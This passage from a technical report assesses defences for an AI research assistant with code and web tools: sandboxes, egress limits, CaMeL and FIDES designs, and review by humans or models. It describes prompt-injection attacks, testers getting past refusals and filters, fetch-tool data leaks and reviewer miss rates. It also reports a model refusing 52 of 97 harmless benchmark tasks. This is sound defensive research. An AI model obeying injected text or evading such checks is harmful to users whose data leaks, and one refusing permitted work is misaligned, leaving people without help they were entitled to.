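NVIDIA lists eight controls in rough order of importance, starting with access control, a hardened sandbox, egress control and the removal of secrets. This order makes sense when the attacker is a person typing into a chat. But a hostile web page reaches the research assistant through a legitimate employee's question, which access control does not stop. For that threat, the sandbox and egress control should come first.

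#### Limits outside the model

The most common defence the team encountered was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to check inputs or outputs. The testers reliably got past both with false claims of authority, gradual persuasion over several messages, and ordinary-looking development tasks that had harmful side effects.

NVIDIA explains that a language model enforces both defences, so they are as unpredictable as the model they are meant to control. By contrast, a persuasive message has no effect on a network rule.

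The tests give this argument some support. Where egress controls were strict, the team couldn't connect directly to the agent's environment and had to work entirely by talking to the agent. This was slower and less reliable, partly because they had to get around output filters and restart sessions after the agent began refusing requests. Those refusals came from the model, so its resistance was still useful when egress was restricted. NVIDIA does recommend recent frontier models, but as the last of the eight controls.

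For the sandbox, NVIDIA suggests Docker, a virtual machine or its own OpenShell software. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in recommending OpenShell, but the argument for limits outside the model applies equally to another company's sandbox. NVIDIA describes OpenShell as combining a list of approved network destinations with two Linux features, Landlock for restricting files and seccomp for restricting system calls. Both features are part of the Linux kernel, so on their own they don't protect against a flaw in that kernel. Under NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance, a company worried about such flaws should add a virtual machine.

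### Code execution as a hosted service

The company could also let its model provider run the code. The REPL would then have no access to the company's server, and the provider would maintain the sandbox. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* and Google's *Code execution* describe such tools. OpenAI and Google also have newer services that give an agent a whole Linux workspace.

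| Service | Where the code runs | Network access for the code | How long files last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code execution tool | A container on Anthropic's servers | None | Up to 30 days, if the developer reuses the container |
| OpenAI's Code Interpreter and hosted shell | A hosted container, which OpenAI calls a "fully sandboxed virtual machine" for Code Interpreter | Off by default, with an optional list of allowed sites | Code Interpreter's data disappears after 20 minutes without use |
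| OpenAI's sandboxes for agents | A Linux workspace that OpenAI runs | On by default, or limited to between 1 and 100 named hosts, or off | Until the session ends, or about an hour after contact stops |
| Google's code execution tool | A Python environment for the Gemini API | Not documented | Not documented, but output files come back with the response |
| Google's environments for managed agents | A Linux sandbox that Google runs | On by default, or limited to listed sites, or off | 7 days after the last use |

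Network defaults differ even within one company. OpenAI's hosted shell blocks outgoing connections unless an administrator has approved a list of sites and the developer's request includes a network policy. OpenAI's *Containers* offers only two policies, a list of allowed domains or no access. Its newer agent sandboxes leave the network open unless the developer closes it. A developer who moves from the hosted shell to these sandboxes could open the network without noticing.

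OpenAI provides a good safeguard against this. A company can save a template with the network disabled, and the settings for an individual session can't widen the template's network access. The company can then disable the network once instead of relying on every developer to do it.

Google's workspaces also start with open network access, and adding an allowlist doesn't necessarily restrict it. Several of Google's examples list one or two sites and then an asterisk, which permits every other site. These lists determine which requests carry a credential, but they don't restrict where data can go. A developer who copies one of these examples and wants to restrict outbound traffic has to remove the asterisk.

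#### File lifetime and cost

Anthropic creates a new container for each request unless the developer asks to reuse an earlier one. Reuse is convenient for a long analysis, but if the research assistant used one container for everybody, employees could have access to each other's files for up to 30 days. Google's seven-day limit restarts with each use, so a workspace used daily might never expire. OpenAI gives every agent session a separate workspace, which is a better default for a shared assistant.

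Price is unlikely to be an obstacle. Anthropic charges nothing extra for code execution in a request that includes its current web search or web fetch tool. Otherwise, after 1,550 free hours a month, it charges $0.05 an hour with a five-minute minimum, so the Norrvik calculation would cost less than half a cent.

The restrictions on libraries may matter more. Anthropic and Google both include pandas in their code execution tools but don't allow new installations. Google's tool also stops after 30 seconds, which is ample time to calculate a growth rate but not to run a large simulation. Google's workspaces let the agent install packages while it works, which is more flexible but gives untrusted code another way to enter the workspace.

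#### Code beside web search

This isolation does little good if the old REPL stays connected, because the agent can still run code there with the same permissions as before. Anthropic warns that Claude can sometimes use the wrong environment when it has both a hosted code tool and one that the developer runs. A research assistant can easily end up with both, because Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools enable code execution automatically. The company should remove `python_repl` when it adopts the hosted version.

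Code run in Anthropic's code execution tool can't contact the web, but Anthropic's fetch tool can, so the fetch tool needs its own limits. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, a search result, an earlier page or one of the developer's own tools. It refuses addresses that the model composed or that came from the code execution tool.

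This blocks the route by which a REPL without network access could pass a secret to `fetch_page`, but only for Anthropic's own sandbox. A REPL that the company runs counts as one of the developer's tools, so the fetch tool may open an address that the REPL returns. This is another reason to remove that REPL.

Google's equivalent page-reading tool works differently. It accepts up to 20 addresses per request, according to Google's *URL context*. PPC Land's *Google URL context tool now supports PDF analysis and scaled production use* explains that the tool first looks for a stored copy and contacts the live site only if it has none. If it uses a stored copy, the site's owner doesn't learn about the visit. Stored copies make the tool faster but offer little protection against data theft, because an address made up to carry stolen data would be new, so the tool would have no copy and would contact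 the site.

### What isolation leaves open

A sandbox limits what code can reach, but the agent still needs data to work on, has to return results and may need to contact a few sites. An attacker can exploit each of these channels without escaping the sandbox.

#### Data inside the sandbox

Suppose an employee uploads the company's confidential sales figures and asks for a comparison with Norrvik's revenue. The figures have to be in the sandbox for the code to use them. If Norrvik's website contains hostile instructions, the model might write code that alters the figures or includes them in its output. Even a perfect virtual machine would not prevent this, because the code has legitimate access to the file.

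Data can also get into the sandbox without anyone deciding to put it there. OpenAI automatically copies any file in the model's input to Code Interpreter's container, so an employee who attaches a contract to ask about one clause also gives the model's code access to the whole contract. The best protection is to supply only what the task needs, such as five yearly totals instead of the full sales database.

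#### Results that return to the model

The REPL is useful only because its output goes back to the model, and no sandbox network rule covers that route. NVIDIA's testers found agents whose egress controls prevented them from sending secrets out directly or opening the files themselves. The secrets were still in the agents' environment, so the testers persuaded the agents to read and repeat them in the chat.

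That theft worked because the attacker was the person in the conversation. An attacker who controls only a web page wouldn't see the research assistant's answer, which goes to the employee, and would need another way to get the data out, such as `fetch_page`. Blocking the sandbox's network access is therefore more useful against malicious web pages than against malicious users, if `fetch_page` is strictly limited too.

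If a key is stored in a proxy outside the sandbox, an attacker cannot persuade the model to repeat it, because the model never has it. This is the main reason to remove secrets even from a sandbox with no network access, where they might seem harmless.

#### Allowed addresses

A list of permitted sites protects data only if the sites are safe to send data to, and many large ones aren't. Anyone can open an account on a file-storage or code-sharing service. If the company permits such a service so that the agent can read the company's files there, hostile code may be able to upload data to the attacker's account on the same service. OpenAI's restricted mode accepts host names but not individual paths, so it can't allow one account and block the other if they share a host. A proxy that checks the account as well as the host would be safer.

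An agent can leak much less data when it is limited to a list of exact page addresses than when it is limited to a list of sites. If it can request only *N* fixed addresses, each request conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, ignoring its timing. Twenty requests, each to one of 20 fixed addresses, could convey about 86 bits, or roughly 11 ordinary characters. The limit was 40,000 characters when the model could write its own addresses.

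Even a rule about exact addresses can have a gap. Claude's chat product can access memories of a user's earlier conversations, and its fetch tool was also allowed to follow links in pages it had already opened. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul used a hostile website to exploit this and obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and has since stopped the tool from following those links.

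Willison, an experienced critic of such designs, had thought the original rule looked strong because software enforced it and the model couldn't override it. The software enforced the rule correctly, but the rule let the attacker supply the addresses. A company that writes its own list should therefore ask who can add to it or control the pages on it. Where a leak would be serious, Anthropic suggests disabling web fetch, capping the number of requests or allowing only domains known to be safe.

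## Keeping web text out of decisions about code

A sandbox limits the damage that malicious code can do, but the research assistant can also avoid running code that a stranger has influenced. The Norrvik question requires only the addresses of the reports and their revenue figures from the web. The employee's question alone determines which tools to use and which formula to apply. Several designs enforce this division, so that web text can fill in values but can't change the code or which tools are used.

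*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that share one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. An agent restricted in this way can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

Most of the evidence about these designs comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, and some of the data its tools return contains injected instructions. Task completion is the share of user tasks the agent finishes. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

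### Planning before reading

The simplest design is plan-then-execute, in which the model lists its tool calls before the agent reads any outside data. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends keeping that plan unchanged while the agent carries it out. For the Norrvik question, the plan would be one search, two page fetches and one calculation, and a hostile report could not add a file deletion to it.

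Injected text could still change the inputs of the planned tool calls. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. A hostile calendar entry can change what that email says, though it can't make the assistant send a second one.

This gap is serious for a REPL because if the plan includes `python_repl` and the model writes the code after reading the reports, a hostile page can influence the whole program while the agent still follows the plan. The model therefore has to write the code before it reads the reports, leaving blanks for the figures. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a database agent with a Python interpreter, where the model writes the query and the analysis without receiving the data, so the agent can't judge whether the data answers the question. They still recommend a sandbox, partly because the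 user's own request might be hostile.

A looser version, the tool filter, fixes which tools the agent may use but not the order or number of calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the filter's results for GPT-4o on 76 AgentDojo test tasks and finds that attack success fell from 45.7% to 6.5%. Task completion hardly changed, at 67.1% without the filter and 69.7% with it. The filter brings a large gain for little effort, but it leaves the REPL available when a task needs it.

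### Two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a stricter separation with three parts:

- A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results in variables.

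For example, the controller could store Norrvik's 2024 report as `$REPORT` and give the privileged model only that name. The privileged model would output a request for the revenue in `$REPORT`. The controller would then pass the report's text to the quarantined model, store the answer as `$REVENUE` and send its value to the calculator. Willison lets an answer go back to the privileged model only if it comes from a fixed list of categories, because ordinary software can check that it is on the list.

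Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The design also depends on the user's message being safe, so it fails if an employee pastes in text from a malicious page.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later identified another flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person, even though the privileged model chose the right tools in the right order. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such designs, finds that an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan but can cause a wrong answer that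 the plan then uses.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds a custom interpreter. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the trusted model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and which other values it derives from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

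Each value has two tags, according to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*. "Sources" records its origin and "Readers" records who may read it. A plan for the Norrvik question, in simplified code, might be:

```
results = search("Norrvik Instruments annual revenue 2020 2024")
links = ask_quarantined("Find the 2020 and 2024 reports", results, TwoAddresses)
old = ask_quarantined("Revenue in € million", fetch_page(links.first), Number)
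new = ask_quarantined("Revenue in € million", fetch_page(links.second), Number)
answer = growth_rate(old, new, years=4)
```

CaMeL would handle the question like this:

1. The trusted model receives the employee's question and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole program. The agent has not read any web text yet.
2. The interpreter runs the search and tags `results` as public text from the web.
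3. The quarantined model picks two addresses from the results, and `links` inherits the tags of `results`.
4. Before each fetch, the interpreter checks the policy. The addresses come from the web but contain nothing private, so it allows the calls.
5. The quarantined model reads each report and returns a revenue figure. If a report contains instructions to run some code, the quarantined model has no tool to run it with, and the interpreter accepts only a number.
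6. The interpreter passes 250 and 400 to `growth_rate`, which returns 60% in total and 12.47% a year, and tags the result as derived from the web.
7. The agent program shows the employee the answer. The trusted model has never received the text of either report.

The plan doesn't use `python_repl`. The plan is already a program, so it could include simple calculations directly, which removes much of the need for a separate REPL.

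CaMeL's policies are short Python functions that allow or deny a call. Nikolaou and colleagues quote one that allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. A similar rule for the recipient of an email would protect Bob's document, because the interpreter would have recorded that the address came from the notes. It could then block the message or prompt the user.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents CaMeL as a complement to a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish an ordinary message from one containing stolen data, but CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from. The paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a purpose-built language instead.

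### Trust and secrecy labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists were studying in the 1970s. Every value carries a label, and the program combines the labels whenever it combines the values. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to agents in a Microsoft system named FIDES.

A FIDES label has two parts, trust and secrecy. A value that derives from x and y is trusted only if both x and y are trusted, and its permitted readers are

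readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If finance and the board may read the company's sales figures, and the board and the lawyers may read a memo, only the board may read a summary of both.

Two rules for the research assistant, adapted from the FIDES policies, would be:

- **For the REPL:** run a program only if the decision to call `python_repl` and the text of the program are both trusted.
- **For outgoing web requests:** send a request only if everyone who could receive it may read every value in it. If V is the set of possible recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, the rule is V ⊆ S. The owner of an outside site could be anyone, so the request may contain only public data.

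| Proposed call | Trust | Secrecy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python_repl` with code based only on the employee's question | Trusted | Public | Runs |
| `python_repl` with code the model wrote after reading Norrvik's website | Untrusted | Public | Blocked |
| `fetch_page` with an address from the search results | Untrusted | Public | Allowed |
| `fetch_page` with an address that contains a confidential sales figure | Trusted | Finance only | Blocked |

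The figures from the web have to reach the REPL separately from the code. If the agent pasted them into the program, the program would become untrusted and the first rule would block it. The developer therefore needs a REPL with one field for code and another for data, like a parameterised database query.

The secrecy rule works only if private data has the right label. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as public by default, so if an employee mentions a secret plan to buy Norrvik, the agent could still leak it in a search query. If the company labelled the whole message confidential, the rule would block every search based on it.

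Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the main model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted. If the next step depends on the text, the main model can query a quarantined model about it and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let it affect the next step.

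Labels can also be less restrictive than the two-model design. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent keeps its tools after reading untrusted text, but the labels limit which calls it can make. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as part of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents.

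### Results on AgentDojo

In tests with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies. But average task completion across the four environments fell from about 84% to 50%. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policies completed about 42% of tasks, so hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

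Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if an AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will appear, so the absence of successful attacks in their test is less impressive than it seems.

The most useful recent results on CaMeL come from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents, in which a coordinator delegates work to specialists, and ran 949 attack cases per model. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results measure only the benefit of separating the plan from the data. They also tested their own extension, multi-CaMeL.

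| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL → CaMeL | Task completion without attacks: no CaMeL → CaMeL → multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

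The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. The coordinator copied web text into its instructions for a specialist, and the specialist's trusted model treated the text as part of a legitimate request. A research assistant that gives web search and Python to separate agents could have the same weakness. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it on any model tested.

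CaMeL reduces task completion less for strong models than for weak ones. GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while GPT-5.5 completed about 15% fewer. Claude Fable 5's completion figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, CaMeL lowered its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

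GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in AgentDojo even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the defence made it less useful and no safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because stronger attacks succeeded against every model in Gray Swan's competition. AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too weak to show how much the best models gain from CaMeL.

Turning on the policies also blocks some harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original 97 tasks, without any attacks, and it completed 49. Their extension, CaMeLoT, which checks a whole plan before any tool runs, completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 harmless tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger planning model might fix many of the 22, but the 17 would need different plans or different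 policies.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for the system under test. When PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injections, protected DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the standard attack never succeeded, but the generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also cut task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%.

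In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) likewise found that targeted variants of 40 AgentDojo cases revealed successful attacks that the originals missed.

A fixed plan should withstand this kind of search better than a filter does, because no wording on a page can add a tool call that isn't in the plan. But there is little direct evidence for this. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. In that test, Progent, the system that checks the values in each call, held up on AgentDojo against a single attack template.

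An adaptive attacker would probably look for mistakes in the labels. Chang and colleagues point out that if a company trusts all internal email, a message from a malicious coworker escapes rules that apply only to outsiders. An agent might also save a hostile instruction to memory in one session and treat it as trusted in the next, so the developer has to control what the agent can save.

Information can also leak through the choice between two permitted steps. Suppose a plan fetches one page if the company's confidential sales rose and a different page if they fell. Neither address contains the sales figure, but a site owner who knows the plan can infer from the request whether sales rose or fell. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags don't protect every plan if they track data but not such branches. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter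 misses some of these dependencies, and FIDES isn't designed to prevent such leaks.

### Limits and costs

These designs work best when the trusted model can foresee every step. Suppose Norrvik's 2020 report gives revenue in Swedish kronor and refers the reader to a separate page of exchange rates. An ordinary agent would open that page, but a CaMeL program could do so only if the trusted model had planned for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most tasks that failed under CaMeL did so because the model committed to a plan before seeing any data.

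Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right sequence of steps depends on the data. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests more tasks of this kind. GPT-4o completed far fewer of them with any of the defences built on it than without one. The highest completion rate with any defence was 53.4%, from a model trained to resist injections. The same model had completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo.

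Open-ended requests, which most need a flexible agent, also help attackers. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

A fixed plan can also fail without anyone noticing. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents request data on one machine or period, receive data for a similar one, and carry on. The research assistant might fail to find Norrvik's 2024 report, receive the 2023 revenue instead, and still divide the growth over four years. The plan should therefore require the year along with the revenue and stop if the year is wrong.

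Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 CaMeL policies for tools with side effects in AgentDojo's four simulated environments, plus rules for tagging the output of 46 other functions. A research assistant with four tools needs far fewer. But Willison, who has long experience of application security, is uneasy about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

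Model calls aren't necessarily the main expense. The Norrvik plan above uses four, one to write the program and three to read web text, compared with six in the ordinary loop. The quarantined model can also be smaller and cheaper than the trusted one. But developers have to document what every tool returns, as they do for other agents that write code. CaMeL also checks each policy only when the program reaches the call, so if a plan's last step breaks a rule, all the earlier steps have already run.

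None of these designs can verify that a figure is true. If a hostile page gave Norrvik's 2024 revenue as €500 million instead of €400 million, CaMeL would accept it as a valid number and report growth of 100%, or about 18.9% a year. Every label would be correct, and no policy would block the result. A rule that accepted only trusted figures would prevent this but make the web useless as a source.

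One partial remedy is to combine several sources so that a single false one can't distort the result, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for agents that process many documents. For example, the plan could take the median revenue from five independent pages. If no more than two pages were false, the median would still fall within the range of the other pages' figures. But many sites copy their figures from the same company report, so all five pages may rely on one source.

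## Human approval, automated review and monitoring

Before the research assistant starts work, a sandbox or a fixed plan sets limits on what it can do. An approval step is used during the work, when a person or a second model decides whether some of the agent's proposed actions go ahead. Approval works best when the reviewer can tell what an action will do, which is often difficult with a Python program.

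### What the person approves

The approval step comes between the model's tool call and its execution:

1. The model outputs a tool call.
2. The agent program checks the call against its rules. It runs some calls at once, refuses others and holds the rest.
3. For a held call, the program shows a person the tool's name and input, and waits.
4. If the person approves, the program runs the call. If not, it returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model can try something else.

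The program has to enforce the wait for human approval, because the model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first. OWASP suggests building the approval step into the tool itself or into the system behind it.

If the company gave the research assistant an email tool, the approval request would show the recipient, subject and message, which the employee could check in a few seconds. A request from `python_repl` might show thirty lines of code. To judge them, the employee would have to know what each library function does, which files the code opens and what the variables from earlier calls contain.

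Even a programmer can't always judge a command by reading it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They point out that a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The result depends on a file that the command reads but the approval request doesn't show.

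How well approval works also depends on the reviewer's skills. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could rely on approval at first because most of its users were developers who could read commands. For Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, Anthropic used a virtual machine instead. An employee who asks about Norrvik's revenue is probably more like a Cowork user, so having them approve Python code would mostly shift the blame to them.

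### How often people approve

Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. By August they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they evidently read some requests closely, but people may also have more reasons to dislike a plan than a single command.

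An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing manual approval. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so real users may do better. But even if they rejected three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

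Developers' own accounts suggest a similar problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. Heavier users may hear of more problems and also approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

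Code review shows a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period in the same projects, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the rise.

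Many users also approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval request. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow everything sent to an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent in practice. A research assistant with the rule "always allow `python_repl`" would have no approval step for its most powerful tool.

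For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. But written rules aren't automatically better than live decisions. In an experiment they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and rules that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or using automated review.

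Experienced users rely more on interrupting the agent. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that the share rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt more often as they gain experience, in 9% of work steps compared with about 5% at first. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but a Python program can delete a folder before anyone has time to read the code.

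### Fewer and clearer requests

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands run without approval within set limits on file and network access. The user gets a request only when a command needs to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut requests by 84%.

Reducing the number of requests won't by itself make people careful, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. But a request to reach something outside the sandbox can also be easier to judge. If the research assistant's REPL runs in a sandbox with no network access, the employee never has to approve a growth-rate calculation. They might only have to decide whether the code may contact a central bank's website for exchange rates, and the request can name that site.

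A system can also show users a command's effects instead of its text. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can review one list of changed files at the end of the session. The agent also receives a list after each command and can undo its own mistakes. The agent undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

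### Review by a second model

A second model can make these decisions without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that interactive sessions have started in this mode on every plan since release 2.1.283. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

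Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the reviewer, which it calls a classifier, handles a command:

1. The agent program runs read-only actions and edits to files in the project without review. It suspends any user rule that would approve all Python or shell commands, because the reviewer would otherwise never receive the riskiest ones.
2. For other actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of tools.
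3. A fast first check answers only "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first check blocks the action, the model reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.
5. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks a person.

Leaving out the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and leaving out tool output keeps instructions on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. But the reviewer then sometimes can't tell where a value came from. For example, if the research assistant's code contacts an address, the reviewer wouldn't know whether the agent found the address in a search result or invented it.

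OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, described in *Auto-review*, in which a separate agent reviews requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. The main agent keeps the same sandbox and limits, and only the reviewer changes. OpenAI states that this doesn't guarantee security and that the reviewer never evaluates actions inside the boundary.

#### Published error rates

A reviewer can make two kinds of error, blocking a harmless action or allowing a dangerous one. Anthropic published these rates for the original version of auto mode:

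| Test set | Error measured | First check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying to use but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

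Most blocks may still be false alarms, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones. The reviewer would block 83 of those and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. That many false alarms is acceptable when each one only makes the agent retry once, but a person who had to check every block would soon tire.

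In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, while the human testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. The reviewer missed 12% of artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic improved it against them. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% without auto mode, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation.

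*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode and reported less favourable results. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits, which never reached the reviewer. The reviewer allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

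Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their cases to be hard. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since then. Even so, other agents could have the same gap in coverage. If a second model reviewed the research assistant's calls to `python_repl` but not to a file-editing tool, the agent could use the file-editing tool to make a change that would have been reviewed in `python_repl`, even if it wasn't trying to avoid review.

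#### Reviewing effects instead of code

A second model that reads only the command has the same difficulty as a person. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command damages files, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. When their reviewer saw only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

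Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox before deciding:

1. It saves a snapshot of the sandbox.
2. It runs the command with the network off and holds back the output.
3. It gives the reviewer a short report of changed files, attempted connections and sensitive files that the command read.
4. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

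With these reports, the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, and harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command. With Claude Code's auto mode, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so this figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

This approach would suit a Python REPL well, because a report that the code read no private files and contacted nobody is much easier to check than thirty lines of Python. But code can behave differently on another run or detect that it is in a sandbox, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper.

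#### Reviewers under attack

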